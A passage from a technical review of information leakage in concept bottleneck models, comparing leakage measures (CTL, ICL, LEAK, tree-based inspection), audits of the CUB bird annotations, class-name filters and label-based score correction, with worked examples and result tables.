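| Time pressure | 0.044 | 0.200 | 0.156 |
| Asks for gift-card codes | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0 |
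| Phishing attempt | 1 | 0.690 | 0 |

Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures whether two scores share more information than the true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(Ĉ_i;Ĉ_j)/√(H(Ĉ_i)H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i;C_j)/√(H(C_i)H(C_j))).

Suppose half of all emails open with a greeting and half contain a link, independently of each other, so the true concepts share no information. The link score is always 0.9 or 0.1, but the greeting score takes four values because it also depends on whether there is a link. The greeting score has an entropy of 2 bits, the link score has 1 bit, and they share 1 bit, so the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If a person corrects the link score, the greeting score still reflects its original value.

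Parisini and colleagues tested the measures on two CBMs that detected every concept and predicted every class correctly on synthetic images of 3D shapes. The models differed only in how much weight their training gave to learning the concepts. When a simulated user replaced all the concept scores with true values, class accuracy stayed at 100% for one model and fell to about 33% for the other. CTL and ICL were both higher for the second model, indicating more leakage.

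Across eight experimental settings, CTL's correlation with the accuracy that models lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on birds and 0.49 on skin lesions. ICL's correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. Those of oracle impurity, an older measure, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and it did worse than CTL in every setting.

A more basic problem was that oracle impurity was about as high for hard CBMs, which should leak very little, as for leaky soft CBMs. A hard CBM rounds every score to yes or no before predicting the class, while a soft CBM passes on the unrounded scores. The CTL and ICL of hard CBMs were close to zero, as expected. Niche impurity seemed to fall as leakage rose. Galliamov and colleagues used both impurity measures when they removed the most informative bird concepts, so the small difference they found between targeted and random removal needs checking with a better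 measure.

The broader finding that shorter concept lists cause leakage has more support. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the class depended on the concepts in a way the model's linear classifier could not represent.

CTL and ICL can also miss label information, because CTL is computed on one score at a time and ICL on one pair. For example, the last digit of one score could be a random 0 or 1, and the last digit of another could match it in fraudulent emails and differ in legitimate ones. Together the two digits would identify the class of every email, but they would add nothing to either measure, because neither digit alone is informative about the class and the two are independent across all emails.

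### Starting with the least useful concepts

Debole and colleagues look for leakage where it should be easiest to see, in concepts that ought to be useless. Their LEAK score works as follows:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train one simple classifier on the true value of the first concept and another on the model's score for it, and compare their F1 scores.
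3. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to all k.
4. Add up the gaps wherever the model's scores did better, and divide by the largest total that was possible.

In symbols, if F_ℓ is the F1 score from the true values of the first ℓ concepts and F̂_ℓ the one from the model's scores,

LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(F̂_ℓ − F_ℓ, 0) / (k − Σ_ℓ F_ℓ).

Suppose the true values of one, two and three concepts give F1 values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while the model's concept scores give 0.8 each time. The gaps add up to 0.6 and the largest possible total is 1.2, so LEAK is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

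Debole and colleagues tested a standard CBM, trained on human annotations, and four models that get their concept values from a vision-language model. All five used the same human-written concept list for each dataset. On the celebrity photographs, the models predicted "male" or "female" from 39 other attributes.

| Model | Synthetic shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
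| CBM trained on a chatbot's yes-or-no answers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM, trained on CLIP's matches | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM, trained on an object detector's output | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

No model was consistently free of label leakage. On the celebrity data, every model's concept scores predicted the label better than the true concept values did, even with all 39 concepts included, so the scores contained information about the person that was not in any of the annotated attributes.

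A low LEAK score is harder to interpret. VLG-CBM had the lowest score on the synthetic shapes, but its class predictions there were little better than guessing, and concept scores that contain almost no information cannot leak much. The low values for birds may also be partly due to class-level annotation, if Debole and colleagues used it, as most researchers do with this dataset. The true values of a modest number of concepts would then nearly identify the species, and the model's scores could hardly identify it better. The published work covered here compares CTL, but not LEAK, with how models respond to corrections.

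### Why a label proxy scores zero

The CTL of a concept subtracts the information that its true value gives about the label, so that the measure doesn't penalise good evidence such as bone spurs in an arthritic knee. But the true value of "phishing attempt" is the label itself, so its CTL is zero no matter how well the model scores it.

Adding "phishing attempt" to the first three concepts in the email table improves the model's average CTL, lowering it from 0.39 to 0.29. A list made up entirely of restatements of the label would have no measurable leakage by this measure.

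Adding "phishing attempt" doesn't change LEAK. This concept correlates with the label more strongly than any other, so it comes last. Its true value brings F_ℓ to 1, so there can be no gap. It also adds 1 to both k and the sum of the F_ℓ, which leaves the denominator the same. In the example with three concepts, LEAK stays at 0.6/1.2 when "phishing attempt" is added as a fourth.

Comparing the measures with the effect of corrections cannot expose this fault, because a model whose concept list includes a restatement of the label responds very well to corrections.

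A label proxy may also reduce real leakage. Networks leak more when their concepts omit information the task needs, and a list that contains the label omits none. Top-M selection that picks a label proxy could therefore give a lower CTL than a method that avoids one. The lower CTL would be accurate, because the scores would contain less hidden information, but the bottleneck would explain less.

### Six architectures compared

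In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues used CTL to compare six architectures on the bird dataset and two datasets with annotated object parts. The three hard architectures are an autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of a stochastic CBM, which models which concepts tend to occur together. The three soft ones are a standard CBM, a CEM, and a minimal CBM, which adds noise to its concept representation during training.

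The hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset. The soft models consistently had more, especially on the two datasets of object parts. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Type | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | Hard | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| Stochastic CBM, separate estimate per image | Hard | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| Stochastic CBM, one estimate for all images | Hard | 73% | 10% | 52% |
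| Standard CBM | Soft | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| CEM | Soft | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Minimal CBM | Soft | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Ordinary network | No bottleneck | 73% | 77% | 89% |

The most revealing results are from the middle dataset, PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts. Many classes share concepts such as "quadruped head" and "car body". A classifier given the true value of every concept is right only about 12% of the time. The soft models used the same 40 concepts and were right 71% to 75% of the time, so roughly 60 percentage points of their accuracy came from something other than which parts were present.

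This comparison is easier to interpret than CTL, and anyone with true concept values can make it. It also casts doubt on Alshami and colleagues' suggestion that the soft models' near-perfect concept accuracy (98% to 99% on PartImageNet) limits their leakage.

CTL also fails to detect when a model recognises the species first and then reports the attributes annotated for it, a fault that class-level annotation encourages. The model's scores then contain exactly as much information about the label as the annotations do, so its CTL is zero.

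Alshami and colleagues tested for hidden label information with edited bird images in which one attribute replaces another. The six models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases and correctly predicted that the old one was absent in 50% to 61%. They seem to have learned which attributes occur together in each species more than how to detect each one.

Tracing the scores back to image regions gives a similar impression. On Pascal-Part, between 5% and 10% of the evidence for a concept lay inside the annotated part, depending on the model and the tracing method. The parts cover about 5% of the image on average, so the evidence was hardly more concentrated on the right part than if it had been spread evenly. But the tracing methods often disagreed about which model was best, so they are better for showing a general weakness than for ranking models.

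### Concepts that mean nothing

If a model's accuracy depends on what its concepts mean, it should collapse when the concepts are meaningless. Tapli and colleagues gave a CBM random letter strings as concepts, and its accuracy stayed above 85%. They also tried terms from Roman law, which are real concepts but have nothing to do with the images. With enough texts, CLIP's similarity scores preserve most of the information CLIP encodes about the image, whatever the texts say.

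Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffles real concepts by randomly reassigning each training image's full set of concept values to another image. Concepts that usually occur together still do, but they no longer describe the image they are assigned to. Park then retrains each model and measures how well it predicts the class.

On a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, random guessing gives 1% accuracy. With shuffled concepts, a hard CBM reached 1.0%, as did Park's own model, which is also hard and groups concepts that tend to occur together. A stochastic CBM reached 5.0%. The label-free CBM reached 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with unshuffled concepts.

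Shuffled concepts can't be predicted from the image, so a network does best by giving each concept roughly the same score for every image. Those scores may still differ slightly between images, but the hard models fail because they round the scores, which removes any such differences. The label-free CBM's classifier receives the unrounded scores and can use the differences.

In practice, a builder would probably have noticed a problem, because the label-free CBM normally discards concepts it has not learned well. This filter would have removed every shuffled concept if Park had not turned it off.

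Correcting concept values in the models trained with unshuffled concepts led to the same conclusion. After 50 corrections in random order, the label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the hard CBM's rose from 62.0% to 64.0%. On a similar task with ten classes, the label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. The "true" values used in these corrections came from CLIP, not people, so some may have been wrong.

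Removing concepts can reveal as much about leakage as scrambling them. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which CEMs lost almost no accuracy at classifying birds when researchers removed up to 90% of the annotated concepts. A person reading the remaining concepts would learn little about how the model tells birds apart, although some researchers consider this kind of leakage useful.

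These tests measure what a model can do without meaningful concepts, but not how much it bypasses the meaning of good concepts when it has them. They also fail to detect label proxies. If a hard CBM had "phishing attempt" in its concept list, it would do no better than guessing after shuffling, because shuffling breaks the link between that concept and the email. This result would correctly suggest that the model depends entirely on the meaning of its concepts, but it would not reveal that "phishing attempt" means the same thing as the class.

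### One number, two readings

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* detects leakage using information gain, the same quantity that top-M selection uses to choose concepts. The method first builds a decision tree from yes-or-no concept values, then lets the tree split the remaining groups further by the unrounded scores. It counts any information gain from the extra splits as leakage, because that label information was not in the yes-or-no values.

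In the example of 1,000 emails, 400 apply time pressure, and 260 of those are fraudulent. Suppose the model's scores for these 400 emails range from 0.5 to 1, and that 180 of the 200 emails scoring above 0.8 are fraudulent, as are 80 of the other 200. Splitting at 0.8 lowers the average entropy within the 400 emails from 0.93 to 0.72 bits. Averaged over all 1,000 emails, the gain is about 0.086 bits.

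The tree method would measure 0.086 bits of leakage. A builder who ranks concepts by the information gain of their scores would count this leakage along with the 0.044 bits from the concept itself, for a total of 0.130 bits. Time pressure would therefore rank higher, though about two thirds of its gain may be unrelated to time pressure.

The right reading depends on what the score measures. If emails with higher scores really do apply more pressure, the extra information belongs to the concept. In an earlier example, counting how often each email applied time pressure also raised the gain, and that was not leakage. The tree method assumes that a yes or a no fully describes a concept, which suits "asks for gift-card codes" better than "time pressure".

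A concept that restates the label also gets opposite results. It ranks first, but after the tree has split the emails by the true value of "phishing attempt", every group contains only one class, so no further split can have any gain.

### Testing before and after top-M selection

The easiest test before selection is to calculate each concept's gain from the exact scores and again from the scores rounded to yes or no. If a concept drops far down the ranking after rounding, its original place depended on small differences in the scores. The builder then has to decide whether those differences describe the concept's strength, usually by looking at examples with high and low scores.

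With a few hundred inputs annotated with the concept's true values, a practitioner can also compute the information gain from those values. If the rounded scores have more information about the label than the true values do, the model makes different mistakes in different classes, and rounding will not fix the leakage. If the true values alone have a high gain, the concept may be good evidence, an artefact or a restatement of the label, and the tests in this section cannot distinguish between these.

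She can also add decoys to the pool, such as random strings or legal terms, and score them like the real candidates. If decoys reach the top M, the scores predict the class whatever the concepts are called, and the ranking does not select concepts for their meaning. Shuffling the class labels would not reveal this, because the decoys' scores really are related to the class. If no decoy reaches the top M, that is only mildly reassuring about leakage, because label proxies would easily outrank the decoys.

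The first test to try after selection is to round the trained model's concept scores to yes or no and run its classifier on the rounded scores. This needs no annotations. If accuracy drops, the classifier relies on more than whether each concept is present. If accuracy holds, the yes-or-no answers at least account for most of the predictions.

Correcting the concepts on annotated test inputs is more informative. With a good bottleneck, accuracy should rise gradually as concepts are corrected. A fall in accuracy is a clear sign of leakage. If accuracy jumps to nearly perfect after one particular concept is corrected, that concept may restate the label, as "attractive" seems to have done in the celebrity ranking.

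Retraining on shuffled concepts tests whether a model with the selected list and architecture can classify accurately without relying on the concepts. The builder should run this test with the final M concepts, since a model with thousands of scores has many more ways to pass information than a model with 20. If accuracy on the shuffled concepts is well above chance, good accuracy with the real concepts is no evidence that their names matter.

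Finally, she can compare the CTL of the top M concepts with that of M concepts chosen at random from the same pool, using the same architecture and inputs not used for selection. If the top-M model leaks more, ranking by information gain has probably favoured scores with hidden label information. If it leaks less, the selected concepts may cover the task better, or one of them may be the label under another name. CTL can't distinguish these two explanations, so she still has to read the list of selected concepts to check for a renamed label.

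## Audits of datasets and concept lists

Information gain is calculated from the concept values a builder supplies. If someone used the class labels to produce those values, or included a class name among the concepts, the affected concepts will rank highly as if they were evidence. Researchers have found both problems in practice. The most detailed audit covers CUB, the bird dataset used for many of the results described so far.

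### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Each CUB photograph has two sets of concept values. For the per-image set, one crowdworker marked each attribute as present or absent and rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues introduced the class-level set, which gives each species the majority vote for each attribute across its images. CBM researchers usually train on the class-level set.

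In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the two sets agree on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the pairs with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%, so doubtful annotations explain little of the mismatch.

Part of the mismatch arises because a class-level label can give the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of view. Voting also erases differences within a species. If most photographs show brown females, a male's red plumage counts as absent. The crowdworkers made mistakes too, such as marking tail concepts in a photograph that shows only a head. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present but the class-level label was absent. Hidden body parts would mostly produce the opposite pattern, so voting and mistakes probably explain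 more of the mismatch.

Very high concept accuracy can be a warning sign, because a model can match the class-level labels just by recognising the species. On test photographs, a standard CBM trained on class-level labels matched 95% of those labels but only 81% of the per-image annotations.

Class-level labels can also distort a ranking by information gain. Suppose half of the species have a dark back and half have a forked tail. Class-level labels match the per-image annotations in 90% of photographs for the back but only 70% for the tail, which is harder to see, and mismatches are equally common in both directions. The gain of a class-level concept equals its entropy, so both concepts get 1 bit. The per-image annotations would give gains of about 0.53 bits for the back and 0.12 for the tail. A ranking based on class-level labels does not show that a user would often be unable to check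 the tail.

### What the annotated concepts can predict

Saralajew and colleagues then trained logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and a small neural network to identify the species from the per-image annotations alone. The network did best, with 37.5% accuracy on test birds. CBMs and CEMs that learn from the photographs commonly exceed 70%.

They left the class-level values out of this test because each species has its own fixed pattern, which a classifier could simply look up.

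They also caution against treating 37% as a ceiling, and call it the centre of a "reference band". Annotation errors make the concepts look less informative than they are, and a yes-or-no label cannot record a shade of colour. A model can also be more consistent than the people who labelled its training data. If workers overlook yellow wings in one out of five photographs that show them, a network trained on many such photographs can learn to give every yellow wing a score of about 0.8, which gives a classifier more information than annotations that are sometimes wrong.

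The classifiers might also have been more accurate with more training data, since they had about 24 photographs per species from which to learn the meaning of 112 noisy values. A CBM might therefore score 70% without label leakage, but the gap is large enough to justify checking where the extra accuracy comes from.

### Recovering the species from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to its concept scores. If the probe correctly identifies fewer birds than the model does, the model may be using information that its scores do not show. They repeated the test with the scores rounded to yes or no.

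| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on exact scores | Probe on yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM trained on per-image labels was 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying birds than the probe on its concept scores. A probe on its internal vectors reached 68.6%, so those vectors contained the missing information, which a person reading the concept scores would not see. The gaps for the standard CBM are smaller and may only reflect differences in how the researchers trained its classifier and the probe.

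Rounding barely affected the models trained on class-level labels, because it leaves each species' fixed pattern intact. The rounding test recommended earlier would therefore reveal little wrong with these models, even if they recognised the species first and filled in the concepts afterwards.

### Limiting each concept to a small patch

Most concepts in CUB describe one part of a bird, but an ordinary network can use the whole photograph to score them. Saralajew and colleagues tested how much this matters with BagNet, a type of network that processes an image in small patches. For concept i in photograph x, the score is

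s_i(x) = max_{u,v} cos(z_i(u,v), p_i),

where z_i(u,v) is the list of numbers that the network computes for the concept at position (u,v), and p_i is a list it learns to associate with the concept. The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Only the best-matching patch counts, so the researchers know exactly which part of the photograph produced each score.

They trained these models to predict the class-level concept labels but not the species. They then used a probe to try to identify the species from the scores.

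| Area visible to each score | Accuracy on class-level concepts | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting the concept scores to patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, lowered species accuracy by 29 percentage points but concept accuracy by only five. Much of the species information in ordinary concept scores therefore seems to come from outside the part that the concept describes.

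The smallest patches are harder to interpret because they cannot show a wing pattern or the shape of a bird. Changing from ResNet50 to BagNet may also affect the results in ways unrelated to the smaller view. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of where the information enters, without assigning an exact share to each cause.

They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, but the 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels. The same design reached only 25% with per-image labels, so the reference band has to be wide to include both 25% and 43%.

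Training on the species as well as the concepts raised the probe's accuracy at identifying birds from 43% to 55% for 33-pixel patches, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Ranking concepts by the information gain of the resulting scores would favor scores that help identify the species, even if they describe the bird less accurately.

The length of a network's internal feature vector can also carry class information. In a standard CBM, a longer vector makes many concept scores more extreme at once. When the researchers removed the effect of length, concept accuracy barely changed, but species accuracy fell from 40% to 3%. They conclude that length carries class information. That may be true, but the change also compressed the scores into a narrow range, which could have made the classifier harder to train. The whole-image model's scores in the table don't depend on length either,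 yet they are enough to identify 72% of the birds.

### Heads in place of wings and tails

A score based on one small patch could still come from the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues used CUB's records of where each bird's parts are to check whether the best-matching patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right one. They included only photographs in which the part was visible and the model had correctly reported the concept.

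| Part described by the concept | Patch near the part, class-level training | Patch near the part, per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level training, the model often used the head to score concepts about the rest of the body. If a species with yellow wings also has a distinctive black cap, the cap may predict the label "yellow wing" better than the wings do. Per-image training weakened this shortcut, but the model still rarely used the areas near tails or legs, which are small and often at the edge of the bird.

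The researchers also blurred the part that each concept describes and measured the change in that concept's score. For the model with 33-pixel patches, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by an average of 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring the parts described by other concepts lowered their scores by only 0.14.

The CEM's concept scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the relevant part was blurred, compared with 0.017 when the blur was in a random place. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would see almost no reason for the change.

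This also affects corrections, because if a user looks at a wing and corrects its score, the classifier may use the new value as information about the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, and they audited only this dataset, so the size of the problem in other datasets is unknown.

### Class names in the concept list

Some researchers deliberately include class names in their concept lists, as Mehra, Mittal and colleagues (2025) do in *Model-agnostic Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* when choosing training data. *CEIR* (2023) also keeps concepts related to the classes and tags them with the class label, because it aims to produce a useful representation of each image.

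Several methods meant to explain decisions try to remove class names from their concept lists. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares each concept with each class name using two language encoders, which turn phrases into lists of numbers. It deletes any concept whose combined cosine similarity to a class name is above 0.85.

For a task with ten classes of small photographs, GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts. The filter deleted ten of them, including "a cat", "a plane" and "cars". Oikarinen and colleagues also trained a model without any of their filters, and its three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car". Its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 86.3% for the filtered model. With 1,000 classes, turning off only the class-name filter added 291 concepts and changed the accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. In both tests,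 accuracy changed too little to reveal that the concept list contained class names.

Other builders search the concepts for class names. Yang and colleagues replace a class name with a broader term, changing "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" to "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". They also delete a concept if it contains every word of a class name in any order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake". Wang and Paschke delete any concept that contains all or part of a class name, regardless of capitalization. They do this before selecting concepts with lasso, which would otherwise tend to give class names large weights.

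Not everyone applies such a filter. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) follows the rules of Oikarinen and colleagues but treats this one as optional.

### What a text filter misses

A word search misses synonyms. For the class "cat", it would delete "looks like a cat" but keep "feline face". If it also matches parts of words, it would delete "scattered spots", because "scattered" contains "cat".

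A similarity filter can recognise some synonyms, but the cut-off is arbitrary. At 0.85, the filter deleted "truck driver" for being too similar to "truck", although a person could look for a driver in a photograph. But in a label-free CBM for 1,000 classes, "groom" passed the filter and helped to explain a prediction of "bridegroom". In another label-free CBM, "a poodle" was among the most influential concepts when the model misclassified a toy poodle as a miniature poodle. That concept narrows the options to a few breeds but cannot explain why the model chose one of them over the others.

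Medical models use similar filters. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) keeps the cut-off of 0.85. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.9 and an encoder trained on medical images and text to filter concepts for detecting pneumothorax on chest x-rays. This filter removes "collapsed lung", the everyday name for pneumothorax, only if the encoder rates the two phrases as similar enough.

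*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model classified a skin lesion as melanoma and the concept that contributed most was "cancer". Melanoma is a cancer, so a user cannot check that concept without making most of the diagnosis. This is a single explanation and does not show how common such concepts are in medical models.

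Artefacts are even harder to catch, because their names need not resemble any class name. "Forest path" doesn't resemble a bird's name, so it would pass every filter described here. The Mechanistic CBM, a model built by De Santis and colleagues, forbids class names in its naming step. In its explanation for a photograph of a bridegroom, the largest contribution came from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet". A person can easily check that concept, but it describes someone else in the picture, and the model may do worse with a bridegroom photographed alone.

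Filtering names also does nothing about label information in the scores, such as the leakage that Park found in label-free CBMs.

A builder can also ask for better concepts at the start. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that a concept should be something a person can see without further reasoning, such as "tail" instead of "animal". They ask GPT-4 for the visible parts of each class, then for the shape, colour or size of each part. This rules out concepts such as "cancer" more reliably than a list of forbidden words, although the prompts still give GPT-4 the class names.

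### Correcting concept scores with the label

Even a carefully worded concept can end up as a label proxy if the builder uses the label to set its values. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, do this in CB-LLM, a text classifier. They ask ChatGPT for concepts for each class, then score every training text by its similarity in meaning to each concept. Because these scores are often wrong, they correct them with the class label. For a text x with label y, the corrected score for concept i is

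S′_i(x) = S_i(x) if S_i(x) > 0 and concept i came from the list for class y, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose "overpriced" is on the list for negative restaurant reviews. A customer complains about the prices but loves the food and leaves a positive review. The correction sets the score for "overpriced" to zero, even though the concept applies to the review.

The effect on information gain can be large. If 40 of 500 positive reviews and 100 of 500 negative reviews complain about prices, the gain of "overpriced" is 0.022 bits. After the correction, the concept appears only in the 100 negative reviews, and its gain rises to 0.11 bits.

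A meaningless phrase could have an even higher gain, the maximum of 1 bit, if it were on the negative list and had a slightly positive similarity to every review. The correction would leave that similarity above zero for all the negative reviews and set it to zero for the rest.

CB-LLM does not rank concepts by information gain, so these numbers show what would happen if a builder used its corrected scores to select concepts. The correction did raise test accuracy on all four CB-LLM datasets.

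| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The model is not given the labels of test texts, so these accuracies are genuine. But the correction trains each concept score partly to recognise a class, which would raise accuracy even if the original scores were correct.

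The concepts keep some of their meaning, because the scores still vary among texts of the same class. When Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as complaining about prices. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to the share of all negative reviews that mention prices.

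### Checking concepts only in their own class

Builders can also leak the label when they choose which concepts to look for in each image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues annotate a training image only with concepts from its true class. To predict a class, their model adds up the scores of the concepts on that class's list. They argue that summing reduces leakage because there is no trained classifier to find hidden patterns in the scores, and two classes with the same list would get the same total.

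That addresses how the model uses its scores, but the annotations still contain the label, as in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* and VLG-CBM.

De Santis and colleagues tested VLG-CBM on birds with random words in place of its concepts. To control for the number of concepts that contribute to a decision, they counted how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. For example, if four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is three.

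With random words, VLG-CBM came close to the 76.7% accuracy of an ordinary network while using an average of 1.5 concepts per decision. If the annotations link a random word to a single species, the word works as a label for that species. When the researchers had the detector look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts.

Their Mechanistic CBM uses a more balanced sample. A sparse autoencoder finds features in an ordinary image classifier, and GPT-4.1 names each one. For each concept, the researchers choose up to 500 images in which the feature is active and an equal number in which it is not. Half of the second group is random, and half closely resembles the first group. The researchers spread both groups across the classes, and GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in each image. Training ignores images that GPT-4.1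 has not checked for a concept, instead of counting the concept as absent from them.

With this method, a concept can count as present in an image of any class. But if a feature is active in only one class, there are no active images from other classes to balance the sample. And a concept such as "is a hawk" would still be present only in hawks, even in an evenly sampled set of photographs.

GPT-4.1 agreed with CUB's per-image annotations 69.5% of the time when given 25 photographs at once, and 74% when given them one at a time. CUB's annotations contain many errors, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be higher.

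With about five concepts per decision, the Mechanistic CBM identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 69.1% for the version of VLG-CBM that checks every concept in every photograph. But with ten or more concepts per decision, it did about as well with random words in place of its concepts.
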